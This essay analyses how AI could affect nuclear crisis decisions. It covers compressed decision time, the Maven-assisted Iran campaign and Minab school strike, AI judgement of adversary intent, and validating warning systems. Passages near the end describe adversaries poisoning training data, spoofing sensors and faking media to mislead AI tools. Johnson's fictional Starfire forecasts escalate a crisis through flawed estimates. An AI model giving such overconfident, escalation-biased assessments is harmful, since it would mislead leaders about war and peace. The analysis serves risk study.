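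AI can't extend the deadline that a real attack imposes, but it could help staff dismiss a false alarm before it reaches the president. If a program had shown SAC's duty officer within seconds that the sensors did not support the missile count of June 1980, the bomber crews might never have started their engines. The same speed would be dangerous if the program dismissed a real attack.

Preparing options faster probably helps less. Most options already exist when a crisis begins, so software that adapts them would mainly save the staff time. It might also give the president more to read.

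American commanders have welcomed the general idea, but they don't always say that AI would give a leader more time. According to Breaking Defense, General Anthony Cotton argued in autumn 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage", which usually means deciding better or sooner than an adversary. A commander could have that advantage while the president had less time to think than before, which is not what Mineiro has in mind.

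### How the saved minutes disappear

McDonnell and colleagues also describe "decision time compression", in which AI leaves leaders with less time. The simplest cause is that people use the minutes saved to act sooner. In the time budget for a land-based missile, the president has to decide by minute 19. His briefing ends at minute 11 without AI and at minute 8 with it. If his advisers are used to getting an answer in eight minutes and press him for one, he will decide by minute 16, with no more time to think after the briefing than he would have had without AI.

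Habit could have the same effect more gradually. A staff that trains with software that produces an assessment in seconds may come to regard five minutes as slow. An officer who wants to telephone a radar site, once a routine step, would then have to justify the delay. This seems likely, but it is a guess, because nuclear staffs' exercises are secret.

A rival's technology can also reduce the time leaders have to respond. McDonnell and colleagues cite the historian Edward Kaplan, who found that the change from bombers to intercontinental missiles cut American leaders' response time from several hours to roughly 20 minutes. Even enormous improvements in American warning systems might not have made up for the loss. AI might also shorten response times if it helps an adversary's weapons find and disable their targets faster.

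### A race that neither side wants

Suppose country A installs software that halves its assessment time, and its leaders intend to use the extra minutes to think. Country B's intelligence officers learn about the software but can't tell how A's leaders intend to use it. They know related software could help A find B's mobile launchers or order a strike sooner. B could lose its forces if its planners trust A and are wrong, so they plan as if A can now strike faster.

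B then shortens its own procedures. It might buy similar software, prepare launch orders in advance or leave its lower-level commanders little choice but to use nuclear weapons if someone attacks them. McDonnell and colleagues think that states which fall behind in AI might do the last of these. A's officers now see B's forces becoming quicker, and they can't tell whether B is frightened or preparing to attack. A's president had hoped to deliberate for 11 minutes, but his advisers warn him that B could act in five. A's leaders have lost the time they gained, and both countries can now start a nuclear war faster than they could at the beginning.

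In a crisis, each leader may prefer peace and still worry that the other, for the same reason, will strike first. A simple calculation shows how better weapons could make this worse. Let F be the loss a country suffers if it strikes first, S the larger loss it suffers if it waits and the other side strikes, and q the chance that the other side is about to strike. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, the expected loss from waiting is q × S. Striking first then looks better only if

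q > F / S

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country loses 90 if it strikes first, 100 if it waits and is attacked, and nothing if it waits and no attack comes. To justify striking first, its leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack. If AI makes the other side's launchers easier to find, so that a country that strikes first loses only 50, that threshold falls to 50 per cent. The leader also knows that his rival's threshold has fallen, which gives him a reason to think an attack more likely. If he has less time to check the signs of an attack, he is also more likely to misjudge its probability.

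This argument's weak point is that F and S may be almost equal in a nuclear war. If the victim can retaliate with hundreds of warheads whatever happens, striking first saves very little, and a leader would need to be nearly certain that an attack was coming to consider it. McDonnell and colleagues expect the risk of nuclear escalation to remain low as long as the United States, Russia and China can all retaliate after an attack. They also allow that forces on a hair trigger might make everyone more cautious, provided that all sides understand the danger. They illustrate the race with hypothetical cases, so their argument is best read as an account of incentives.

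### What commanders did with the time in Iran

Conventional war offers some evidence of how people use time that software has saved. In the air campaign against Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials as saying that Maven identified priority targets and helped to choose the weapons for them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff can plan a strike entirely within Maven, doing hours or days of work in minutes. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence with document summaries from Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

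American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the operation nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total had reached 13,000 after a month, which averages more than 400 a day.

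Much of the saved time evidently went into hitting more targets. But that was the Trump administration's choice, since it had demanded an overwhelming assault. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) blame that order for shortening the time staff had to finalise targets. Maven probably made the order feasible. Without it, Central Command might have had to ask for more time or offer a smaller attack.

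The pace did not bring a quick victory, and Iran was still attacking American forces nearly nine months after the first strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the targeting systems don't address whether more strikes lead to success.

### What is known about Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the campaign, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the US responsible. Officers had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

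The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch, as NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. The details about the database come from unnamed officials, but several news organisations have reported much the same error and none of them disputes it.

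AI's role is less certain. Central Command used Maven in the campaign, and Cooper has said that AI helped his staff process information while humans decided what to attack. But nothing published so far shows that an AI system independently chose the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes. The Decoder repeats earlier press reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that number is right, the school may not have been among them.

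The main allegation is that people relied on Maven for checks it wasn't doing. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected the software to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays their account, adds that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which the administration had reduced, reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and no evidence showed a fault in its software, it said. After the strike, the company added functions that re-check the intelligence behind a target, according to an unnamed person.

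Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for failing to spot the school or failing to enter it in the database. They said the compound had probably been on a target list that officials had compiled over decades. Albergotti thinks AI might even have prevented the strike by comparing old images with new ones. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources who spoke to CNN blamed officials for ignoring repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again.

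These accounts can be reconciled. People put the error into the database and left it there, and AI may have contributed by leading other people to think they no longer needed to look for such errors. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. The officials who allege overreliance were directly involved in the investigation, so their account deserves weight, but outsiders can't check it. In mid-October the Pentagon still had not published its findings, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials wanted to wait until after the elections at the earliest.

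### A Taiwan crisis in which experts slowed down

People don't always decide faster when AI advises them. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a workshop on an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan, held at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They offered experts on technology and the region a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

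The experts immediately asked about the system behind the assistant. Before trusting its recommendations, they wanted to know the reasons for them and to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. This questioning added to the group's work, as did fake material. In one part of the scenario, a fake video showed Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president, and the experts had to consider both whether it was real and how an angry American public would react to it.

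The workshop was a structured discussion, so it can't show how much time AI adds. Chivvis and Kavanagh don't give the number of participants or describe a comparison group that handled the same crisis without AI. None of the participants was accountable for a real war, and the AI assistant was hypothetical. The participants' questions are still informative, because a president's advisers would have good reason to ask them too.

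The contrast with Iran may be because Central Command's staff were using an established tool to carry out a decision the president had already made, whereas the experts at Carnegie were using an unfamiliar tool while they debated what the United States should do. Some of the experts' caution would probably fade with practice. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend training partly so that officials can use such tools quickly when time is short, but they also worry that a group under time pressure might go along with the AI. A nuclear crisis could resemble either case, because the president would be deciding whether to act, as the experts were, but his staff might have used the software every day for years.

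### When extra time is worth having

Extra minutes help most when new information will arrive in that time. During Petrov's alarm, a commander who waited until the ground radars could detect a missile would have had much better evidence that none was coming. If he had already received data from every sensor, a few more minutes might have changed nothing.

A longer crisis also gives dissenters more chance to persuade a leader. McDonnell and colleagues believe that most of Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban crisis recommended steps that would have led to nuclear war, and that two officials, Adlai Stevenson and George Ball, eventually won the argument against military action. Historians may dispute how much the two men mattered, but they would have had far less chance to persuade Kennedy if he had needed to decide on the first afternoon.

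Delay does harm when the situation gets worse in the meantime. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that the United States could lose the initiative and always be reacting to its adversary. After a missile launch, some protective measures, such as getting bombers into the air or moving the president to safety, lose their value within minutes. Leaders can reverse these steps, so it makes sense to take them quickly and keep slow deliberation for a nuclear launch, which can't be reversed. But an adversary may mistake bombers taking off for the start of an attack.

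The president in the budget faces a deadline at minute 19 only because he wants to launch on warning. If he planned to wait until the warheads had landed, faster assessment would still help him understand the attack, but he would no longer have to respond before they arrived. That plan works only if enough weapons and communications would survive, so using AI to protect submarines, mobile launchers and command links could give a leader far more time than halving the time an assessment takes. But a state that uses AI to hide its own launchers will probably also want to use it to find its rival's, which leaves the rival's leader with less time.

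If a state keeps launch on warning, its procedures largely determine who uses the saved minutes. No rule can make an American president use all eleven, since he alone decides. But his staff can tell him at the start exactly how long he can wait before he loses the option to launch, and they can assign someone to check the warning against raw sensor data in that time. The Pentagon had civilian-harm teams to examine places like the school in Minab, but according to the investigators, nobody from those teams examined it. If no one has the job of using the extra minutes, whoever is pressing hardest for a decision will probably control how they are used.

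## Can AI help a leader judge what an adversary intends?

In 2025, Iran attacked a US base in Qatar after American strikes on Iranian territory. James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, points out that Iran had calibrated the attack to avoid casualties, and that human analysts recognised this as restraint. The most important point for the president was that Iran apparently didn't want a larger war, and warning sensors could have tracked every missile perfectly without revealing it.

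Leaders need the same kind of judgement before any launch, when the evidence is troop movements, closed roads and ambiguous speeches. Software is already good at detecting the movements, but working out their purpose is much harder.

### One convoy, four explanations

Suppose satellites show missile launchers leaving their base at night. The crews may be on an exercise. Their government may want the satellites to see them, as a signal of resolve. It may fear an attack and be moving the launchers so they would survive one. Or it may be preparing to attack. Better image recognition can help establish how many launchers left and where they went, but all four explanations fit those facts.

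The table below illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100 per cent.

| Purpose | Probability before the convoy | Chance of such a convoy, given this purpose | Probability after the convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 70% | 50% | 64% |
| Signal | 14% | 50% | 13% |
| Precaution | 14% | 80% | 20% |
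| Preparation for attack | 2% | 90% | 3% |

Detecting the convoy with certainty raises the probability of an attack only from 2 to 3 per cent, because convoys are common whatever the purpose. Suppose that crews are also fitting warheads to the missiles, and that they would do so in 1 per cent of exercises, 5 per cent of signals, 20 per cent of precautions and 90 per cent of preparations for attack. The probability of an attack then rises to about 36 per cent, but precaution is still more likely, at 49 per cent. A government that fears a strike does many of the same things as a government planning one, so a leader may not be able to tell them apart even with very alarming evidence.

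The adversary may also not have decided yet. Johnson notes that leaders often revise their plans as new information arrives, so there may be no settled intention to discover. The adversary's decision may even depend on what the leader reading the forecast does next. Software also has few examples to learn from, since little is public about how leaders made decisions in past nuclear crises.

### Seeing the crisis from the other capital

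Marcus Holmes of William & Mary and Nicholas Wheeler of the University of Birmingham think AI could help a leader judge an adversary's intentions. They argued this in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* in 2024 and summarise it in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a report from a research project funded by the Australian government. They want leaders to exercise "security dilemma sensibility". A leader with this sensibility is open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and recognises that his own actions may have helped cause that fear.

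According to the article, AI could help a leader judge an adversary's intentions by searching large amounts of historical and current data for patterns that human analysts overlook. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a press summary of the article, adds that AI offers an unemotional perspective and can help to distinguish the motives of an adversary who has several at once.

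Software could describe how a crisis looks to an adversary without feeling empathy. A frightened staff might spend two days listing signs that an attack is coming. Meanwhile, software could list everything the staff's own side had done in the previous fortnight, find how the adversary reacted to similar steps in the past, and draft an account of the crisis from the adversary's point of view. An officer could do this too, but he may be too busy or worry about seeming soft. If a tool produced the account every morning, he wouldn't have to volunteer it.

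Holmes and Wheeler don't expect AI to replace diplomacy. AI can't experience fear or trust, and they worry that leaders who rely on it too much will neglect the face-to-face meetings in which trust often develops. They would use AI within a strategy that puts direct communication between leaders first.

Holmes and Wheeler illustrate their case with thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, the NATO exercise of 1983, but they have to assume what the software would have concluded. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* considers the same two crises, along with the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have launched nuclear weapons, whereas in each case a person showed better sense. The two arguments don't contradict each other, because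 Brookings imagines a machine that makes the decision and Holmes and Wheeler imagine one that gives advice. But both depend heavily on what the imagined system had learned.

Historians still disagree about how dangerous the Able Archer exercise was, so it is hard to say even now what an AI system should have learned about it. A model trained on the American intelligence reports of 1984 would probably have reproduced the analysts' confidence that Moscow was not really afraid, and nobody could have supplied a correct answer to train it on.

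The lessons of the Cold War may also be of limited use in a present-day crisis. *Surviving the Unmanageable*, an article on nuclear crises in this century, credits empathy, restraint and clear communication with helping to prevent nuclear war during the Cold War, but argues that those conditions can't simply be recreated in a more complex and ambiguous world. It recommends that states cultivate security dilemma sensibility before a crisis begins. If that is right, the kind of tool Holmes and Wheeler propose might do more good in training and peacetime planning, when officers have time to challenge its output, than at the height of a crisis.

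### A probability for every response

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the Pentagon should use AI to estimate how an adversary would respond to each American option. He imagines planners asking what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The software might estimate a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii.

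Peters would use the same method if China had already used a nuclear weapon and the president wanted to retaliate without making the war worse. Commanders could ask which strike was most likely to end the fighting and which was most likely to bring a full-scale nuclear response. Humans would still choose the strike, treating the answer as one input among several.

Numerical estimates are clearer than words. An adviser who calls nuclear retaliation "unlikely" could mean a 2 per cent chance or a 20 per cent chance. In Peters's example, the probabilities of the two nuclear responses add up to 12 per cent, and a president who saw that figure might well leave the naval base alone.

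Peters's software would need as inputs a model of Chinese decision-making, profiles of individual leaders, the position of both sides' forces, China's assumed objectives, and an estimate of how much each side believes is at stake. All of these except the position of forces are already judgements about how the adversary thinks. If planners assume that Beijing has limited aims, the software will probably give a low chance of nuclear use, which will look like a finding even though it follows from the planners' assumption.

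A single probability can also conceal the question on which everything depends. Suppose a nuclear response has a 4 per cent chance if China's aims are limited, and a 36 per cent chance if its leaders believe the survival of their government is at stake. If planners consider the first situation three times as likely as the second, the average is

0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 36% = 12%

A president who sees only the 12 per cent can't tell that the risk is nine times higher in one case than in the other. If he knew, he might first try to convince Beijing that he was not trying to overthrow its government.

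Peters concludes that if AI can predict an adversary's reactions better than humans can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That is hard to dispute, but he offers no evidence that AI can make better predictions. The percentages he gives only illustrate what an AI's output might look like.

### What the tools have reportedly done

Some real cases exist, but outsiders can't learn much from them. Johnson mentions reports that analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani military bases during a recent crisis between India and Pakistan. This reportedly reduced the risk that someone would mistake routine movements for preparations to use nuclear weapons, which is the benefit that advocates promise.

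But Johnson describes the episode in one sentence, without identifying the tools, who used them, or what analysts believed before seeing the output. Readers therefore can't tell whether the output changed anyone's mind. The tools may have only counted vehicles and compared them with earlier images, while people worked out what the movements meant. That would still be valuable, because an accurate count can disprove a frightening rumour. It would be evidence that AI helps with detection, but wouldn't show whether it can infer intent.

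*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) cites reports that Silicon Valley contractors working with American special forces built a tool to predict Taliban attacks. The Taliban attacked often, so a developer could compare many predictions with what happened and correct the software, which nobody can do for nuclear attacks.

Johnson also cites reporting that Rhombus Power, the forecasting firm with the Air Force contract, predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. One correct prediction of a major war is more relevant to a nuclear crisis than thousands about minor events. But we can't judge how strong this evidence is without knowing how many invasions the firm predicted that never happened. American officials also warned publicly of the invasion in the weeks before it, so the prediction doesn't show that software detected something people had missed.

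### How a generated scenario can mislead

Johnson's 2026 argument is about generative AI, which produces text, images and simulations. Older software estimated the probability of an event from data. Planners separately imagined possible futures so that they would be less surprised, without claiming that any would happen. Generative AI can do both at once, and Johnson fears that leaders will mistake an imagined future for a predicted one. He calls the result "synthetic foresight" and describes three ways it could make a crisis more dangerous.

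AI-generated scenarios may make extreme events seem normal. Intelligence analysts have often hesitated to predict catastrophes, because such predictions usually turn out to be wrong and embarrass whoever made them. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter thought this reluctance contributed to the surprise at Pearl Harbor. It does not limit software, which can generate as many catastrophes as a staff requests. If a model keeps generating a Chinese nuclear response to American naval activity near Taiwan, planners may start treating that response as a standard case. But how often an outcome appears depends on the model, its training data and its instructions, so a war that occurs in 40 of 100 generated scenarios does not mean there is a 40 per cent chance of war.

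An AI system may make ambiguous behaviour look hostile. Johnson illustrates this with a short story set in India in 2029, after a bombing in Kashmir. An AI system classifies Pakistani fuel convoys and road closures as escalatory, with "high confidence". An analyst objects that the convoys fit Pakistan's annual exercises, that nobody is fitting warheads and that the hotlines are still working. Ministers raise the readiness of Indian forces anyway, because they don't want to risk her being wrong. Erskine and Miller suggest one reason people might defer to such a label. Language models imitate human expression so well that users take their output for the product of reasoning and a search for truth, even though the systems are built to produce statistically likely text.

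Johnson accepts that software might also lead analysts to dismiss genuine hostility, and a model trained on years of harmless exercises would be quite likely to do so. But he expects a bias towards alarm, partly because the literature that language models train on covers escalation much more than crises that died down. Simulations with language models offer some direct evidence about this bias.

If two adversaries both use AI to forecast what the other will do, each side's reaction may seem to confirm the other's forecast. A similar loop formed without AI when KGB officers sent Moscow alarming reports that they did not believe, and Moscow asked for more. With AI on both sides, the loop could run faster and involve both countries instead of one.

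### From 82 to 95 per cent

Johnson's fictional Taiwan crisis shows how such a loop might work. In 2028, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts move closer to the island after a series of Chinese drills. An AI system called Starfire puts the probability of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours at 82 per cent. An intelligence officer says the Chinese activity could be a show of force or a large drill, and another points out that diplomatic channels are still open. The admiral in charge is thinking about Pearl Harbor and about having to explain to Congress how he lost Guam.

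The Americans raise their alert level, disperse aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons and send more forces. China's commanders see this and fear a strike on their leaders. Their own AI system puts the probability of an American attack within 48 hours at 91 per cent and recommends preparing to hit American forces. China mobilises its missile brigades. Starfire's estimate then rises to 95 per cent.

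The last step, from 82 to 95 per cent, was a mistake. It raised the odds of an attack from about 4.6:1 to 19:1, so Starfire must have treated the mobilisation as roughly four times more likely if China planned to attack than if it did not. But the Americans had visibly gone on alert by then, and China would probably have mobilised out of fear even if it had no plan to attack. If China was about equally likely to mobilise in either case, the mobilisation was no evidence of its intent, and the estimate should have stayed near 82 per cent.

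Starfire could have avoided this error if its developers had made it take account of what American forces had just done. Holmes and Wheeler ask roughly the same of human leaders, so they may disagree with Johnson less than it seems. A tool that ignores its own side's behaviour will tend to classify an adversary's reactions as aggression. With that behaviour included, the tool might be the first source to indicate that the adversary is afraid.

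Johnson presents the story as an illustration, and it can't show how often such a loop would occur. He chose both the systems' estimates and the officers who ignored their colleagues. An admiral so worried about Guam might have gone on alert without any software. Johnson also wrote his stories with the help of language models, including ChatGPT, partly to see how those models represent a crisis. The stories are therefore a small example of the tidy, relentless plots he warns about, but a reader can't tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from Johnson, who was looking for it.

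The feedback could also depend on how much each side knows about the other's software. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that gaps in intelligence about an adversary's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once the two sides are fighting below the nuclear level. Johnson's loop starts before any fighting. If the finding is right, the loop's early moves may be less dangerous than he fears, but the same moves would be much more dangerous during a conventional war.

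### One report, counted three times

Shanahan thinks that the spread of AI through nuclear command and the systems around it may create false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' view of a crisis. His warning applies even if no software ever writes a scenario. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, applies it to software that merges scattered data into one cohesive picture.

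The reason a merged picture can be too convincing is easiest to see with a single doubtful report. Say the probability of an attack stands at 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19, when a source claims that the adversary's forces will move at dawn. Assume that such a report is four times more likely if an attack is coming than if it isn't. The odds become 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent. Then two more reports arrive with the same claim. If they come from independent sources of the same quality, each one multiplies the odds by four again:

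(1 × 4 × 4 × 4) to 19 = 64 to 19, or about 77 per cent

If the two later reports only repeat the first, they add no new evidence, and the probability should stay at 17 per cent. The leader's view of the crisis therefore depends on whether anyone notices the repetition.

It is easy to miss that several reports repeat one person's claim. An allied intelligence service may pass on the claim without naming its source, to protect him, and a journalist may hear it from an official who has read the original report. A language model that summarises all three documents may then write that several sources expect movement at dawn, and another program may count the summary as a fourth source. Shanahan worries about errors of this kind, which spread through connected systems and have consequences out of proportion to their size. Benjamin Zala of Monash University, writing in Erskine's report, wants governments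 to assess the risks of AI in early-warning intelligence from allies that have no nuclear weapons.

Agreement between several AI systems can be misleading. If three agencies use models trained on much the same data, the models may share a mistake, and Johnson warns that their agreement would then look like independent confirmation. Agreement among human analysts can also mislead. In Johnson's account of the Iraq war, analysts knew that playing down Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes would bring a backlash from their superiors, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

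Merging reports can also expose a weak one if the software records their sources, as the Defense Innovation Unit wants its tool to do. Tracing all three reports to one source would greatly help the leader, and a program could probably do it faster than a tired analyst.

### When someone wants the picture to be wrong

In a crisis, an adversary may also try to deceive the tool, the people who read it, or both. An adversary preparing to attack may want the preparations to look like an exercise so that nobody reacts in time, while one that is bluffing may want an exercise to look like preparations for an attack. A third country or a terrorist group might also use deception to make two nuclear powers fear each other.

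One way an adversary can mislead an AI tool is to feed false signals to the sensors it relies on, for instance by transmitting radio traffic from a headquarters that doesn't exist. Software that combines many kinds of evidence has some protection, because troops that don't exist use no fuel and don't appear in satellite images. It loses that protection if it averages the conflicting evidence in a way that hides the contradiction.

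Poisoning happens earlier, when an adversary corrupts the data from which a system learns. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, lists it in Erskine's report among the ways AI could lead a state to use force by mistake. If an adversary corrupts training data a year before a crisis, the system can reach a wrong conclusion even if all the data it receives during the crisis are genuine. Deeks recommends that governments require contractors to show them the data sets, the training process and the system's limitations.

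An adversary may be able to mislead an AI system without access to a computer. If the adversary's launchers leave their bases every month for two years and always come back, any system that learns from experience will come to treat their departure as harmless. The same pattern can mislead human analysts, but an experienced one might ask why the drills had become so regular.

Fabricated video and audio mainly target people. Shanahan expects adversaries to fake statements by political or military leaders, and to use language models to write disinformation that manipulates strategic warning indicators or even a military's internal communications. Even after spotting a forgery, leaders must deal with the public's reaction to it, as the experts in the Carnegie workshop had to. Leaders who expect fakes may also reject a real recording, such as a genuine offer to stand down.

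Shanahan, Kimball and Deeks describe what adversaries could do, but none cites a case in which deceiving an AI tool changed a government's view of a nuclear crisis. The threat is still more than speculation, because armies have always tried to deceive each other and a tool that informs a president would be an exceptionally valuable target.

### Would rival explanations help?

Designers could address much of this criticism by having the software present competing explanations and show how uncertain each one is. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, expects future AI to consist of many specialised models. One might map paths of escalation, another might model how the adversary perceives events, and a third might search for ways to end the conflict. A leader would then see separate analyses of the adversary's fears and of possible ways out of the conflict,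 both of which a single forecast might omit.

This would partly address Johnson's worry about ambiguity, because a display with four explanations and their probabilities is much harder to misread than the label "escalatory". It could also weaken the feedback loop if one of the explanations is always that the adversary is reacting to what the leader's own side has done. It would do less to counter the tendency for extreme events to seem normal, because the leader would see "preparation for attack" listed as a possibility every morning for months.

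More information does not always help a leader under stress. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. Johnson thinks a tool that emphasizes uncertainty could make leaders too cautious. An honest estimate of the chance of attack might be between 3 and 40 per cent, which may be too wide a range to help a president decide what to do.

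Johnson's Taiwan story also suggests that visible uncertainty may not change a decision. The 82 per cent estimate left an 18 per cent chance that no strikes were coming, and two officers suggested other explanations to the admiral. He went on alert because he expected to be blamed if he waited and was wrong. Better displays don't change that incentive, but a president could change it by telling his commanders beforehand that he won't punish them for waiting while they check.

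The most promising uses are probably those in which a human can find out whether the software is right. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes lower-risk uses as those with small stakes, time for human review, clear criteria for evaluation, and failures that people can isolate. Quantifying a nuclear adversary's intentions during a crisis has enormous stakes and no clear criterion for evaluation. By contrast, an analyst can check in minutes whether the software has correctly traced three reports to one source, and can also check its list of what their own forces did last week. Zala similarly thinks people should balance the benefits and risks of AI in early warning by limiting what they use its output for.

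Software could also suggest what to look for next. In the convoy example, seeing the launchers leave barely changed the probability of an attack, while seeing crews fit warheads changed it a great deal. A tool that directed satellites to look for crews fitting warheads would help without having to judge intent itself. Software could also suggest requests to make of the other side. A government that moved its launchers out of fear might agree to bring some back if the United States recalled its bombers, and satellites could check that it had. A government planning to attack would have more to lose by agreeing, though it might still bring a few back if it were willing to wait.

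## How can such a tool be validated without a nuclear war to test it on?

Validating a tool means showing with evidence that it is fit for its intended use under the conditions in which people will use it. For most software, developers collect cases from the field and check that the tool makes few enough errors on them. Nobody has such cases from a nuclear war. Leaders would also learn less from a very low error count than they might expect, because nuclear attacks are so rare.

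### What one alarm is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning tool detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 per cent of the occasions when there is no attack. Before the alarm, the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000. That starting figure is the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs before anyone takes the warning into account. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers:

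P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

An alarm from this very accurate tool is therefore wrong about ten times out of eleven. In ten million such occasions there would be 1,000 attacks, and the tool would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, because there are so many occasions without an attack.

The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on the base rate of attacks. If a crisis raised that rate to 1 in 100, the same alarm would mean a 91 per cent chance of attack. Testers can try to measure how often a tool detects attacks and how often it raises false alarms, but the base rate is a judgement about the adversary. Any single probability of attack shown to a president therefore depends partly on somebody's guess at the base rate, however well the tool did in testing.

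A second sensor can help a great deal. The table continues the illustration, with ten million occasions and 1,000 attacks. Each sensor has the error rates given above, and the two-sensor results include only occasions when both raise the alarm.

| Evidence | Alarms with an attack | Alarms without an attack | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 980 | 10 | 99% |
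| Two sensors that share one false alarm in ten | 980 | 1,010 | 49% |
| Two sensors that share every error | 990 | 10,000 | 9% |

Two independent sensors are convincing because they seldom err together. If each gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time, both will do so together one time in a million. If two sensors share every error, the second adds no information. The third row is the most worrying because a modest overlap in errors halves the value of a double alarm. The shared cause would produce a false alarm on only one occasion in 10,000, so testers could easily miss it.

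### How merging can undo a cross-check

The American practice of comparing data from infrared satellites and radars relies on the second row of that table. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Hruby and Miller (2021) expect AI to increase confidence in a warning by merging these two streams with other intelligence. They cite a report that NORAD was already working on such a system, called Pathfinder, which combines data from military, commercial and government sensors.

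The added confidence may be false. Suppose developers train a single model on thousands of real launches in which the satellite detected a hot flash and the radar picked up a faint return. The model will learn to count faint returns as missiles when there is a flash. If sunlight on clouds then produces a flash while the radar picks up ordinary noise, the model will score the noise as a track, and the display will show that both sensors agree. An officer looking at the radar alone would see nothing worth reporting. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, even though the sensors are physically independent, because the model used the flash to interpret the radar signal.

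Systems that share a model also share its training data and programming mistakes, and they give a hacker a single target. The think tank CNAS (2025) lists how far AI becomes a single point of failure among the main factors that determine nuclear risk. Hruby and Miller add that warning of very fast manoeuvring missiles might rely on different kinds of sensor that are all in space. Those sensors could measure different things, but a solar storm or an attack on satellites might still affect them all.

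Designers could avoid much of this by running a separate classifier, preferably from a different developer, on each sensor and showing the officer both results before any merged one. Testers can check for the problem by pairing a recorded false alarm from the satellite with an hour of ordinary radar noise and seeing whether the radar's score rises, which would mean the tool is counting the satellite twice.

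### Where to set the alarm

A classifier usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. The next table uses the same ten million occasions and 1,000 attacks, again with invented numbers.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
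| Low | 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Middle | 10 | 10,000 | 9% |
| High | 100 | 1,000 | 47% |

Testing can measure a tool's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, but somebody must still decide how much worse a miss is. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can accept a higher threshold for raising an alarm, since it could still retaliate after a miss. Hruby and Miller cite studies suggesting that China worries about missing an attack, and a country with that worry will probably accept more false alarms. So the same software, with the same test results, could be much more dangerous in one country than in another.

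Using a single threshold for every response is also a poor idea. A 1 per cent chance of attack is reason enough to telephone a radar site, which takes little effort, but even a 47 per cent chance would be a terrible basis for launching missiles. Testers therefore need to know what staff will do when the alarm sounds before they can judge whether its error rates are acceptable.

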